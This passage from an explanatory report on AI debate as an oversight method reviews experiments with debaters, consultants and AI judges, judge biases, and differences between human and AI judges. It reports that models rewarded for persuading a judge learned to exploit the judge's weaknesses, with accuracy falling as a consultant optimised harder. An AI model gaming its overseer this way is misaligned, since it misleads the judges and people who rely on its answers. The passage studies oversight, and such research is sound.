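In most of these experiments, the models are instructed to debate but have not been trained to do it. The original proposal was to train them by rewarding the winner, which pushes them much more strongly toward arguments that persuade the judge. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against copies of themselves, the debaters' win rate against other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge also became more accurate.

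Training also raised the rate at which the judge accepted consultants' answers, from 36% to 50%. The debaters' new strategies worked better than the consultants' on a different judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. Perhaps debaters learned to argue well in general, while consultants learned more about what their own judge would accept.

More persuasive debaters do not always make judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues imitated some of the pressure of training by having a debater write four versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive one. This made the debater more successful but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Stronger debating models did make judges slightly more accurate, mainly on questions about a hidden text.

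The pixel game that Irving and colleagues used in 2018 allows a more controlled test, because a computer can calculate each side's best move. In a 2026 version, a judge that had learned to recognise images from random squares saw four of an image's 36 squares. A lone consultant named an answer and chose the squares most likely to convince the judge. As the consultant optimised this choice harder, the accuracy of its answers fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. When an opponent chose some of the squares, accuracy stayed about the same.

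Even so, debate was never more than about three points better than a consultant that made no effort to pick persuasive squares. The opponent mostly prevented the damage that optimisation would have caused and added little information of its own. Debate's advantage also disappeared when the judge was trained on the squares that the players actually chose. On handwritten digits, a judge trained this way was right 96% of the time after consultancy and 92% after the best version of debate.

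Letting debaters agree also had a drawback in this game. Under one rule, the second player could name the same answer as the first before either revealed any squares. Players who agreed had nothing to gain from showing useful evidence, and the judge's accuracy fell to 58%, slightly below its accuracy with random squares. When the second player had to wait until the end to name an answer, accuracy was 88%. A protocol that allows agreement may therefore need to collect the evidence before debaters can agree.

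These experiments suggest that AI systems rewarded for persuading a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and that an opponent can limit this. It is less clear how well an opponent would protect a human judge, because developers can retrain an AI judge on the arguments it will face but can do much less to retrain a human one.

### How people differ from AI judges

Kenton and colleagues suspect that their AI judges had seen many direct questions in training but few debates, which may have made them worse at judging debates. People are more used to hearing two sides of an argument. When the researchers told the AI judges to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy stayed the same or fell, possibly because the judges relied on their own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'. A person would reason about the arguments without being told to, which could help or hurt their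 accuracy.

AI judges also have biases that may differ from people's. The judges in Kenton and colleagues' study often preferred an answer because of its position, especially in debates. When Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 for both debaters and the judge, the judge chose the opposing side's translation 124 times out of 200 and the first side's 67 times. If this was a bias, it would have made opposition look useful on their questions, where the first translation was often wrong. As a judge, GPT-4 also preferred translations by another copy of GPT-4 to those by GPT-3.5, though GPT-4's translations may have been better.

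People may react more strongly than AI models to the tone of a debate. Hostile instructions hardly changed the answers of Qian's models, but the people in de Wit and colleagues' accident experiment found the right answer much less often after an unpleasant chat about an unrelated subject. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Qian's instructions asked for tough criticism, not insults. Still, a level of hostility that makes no difference to an AI judge could make the official less willing to change her mind.
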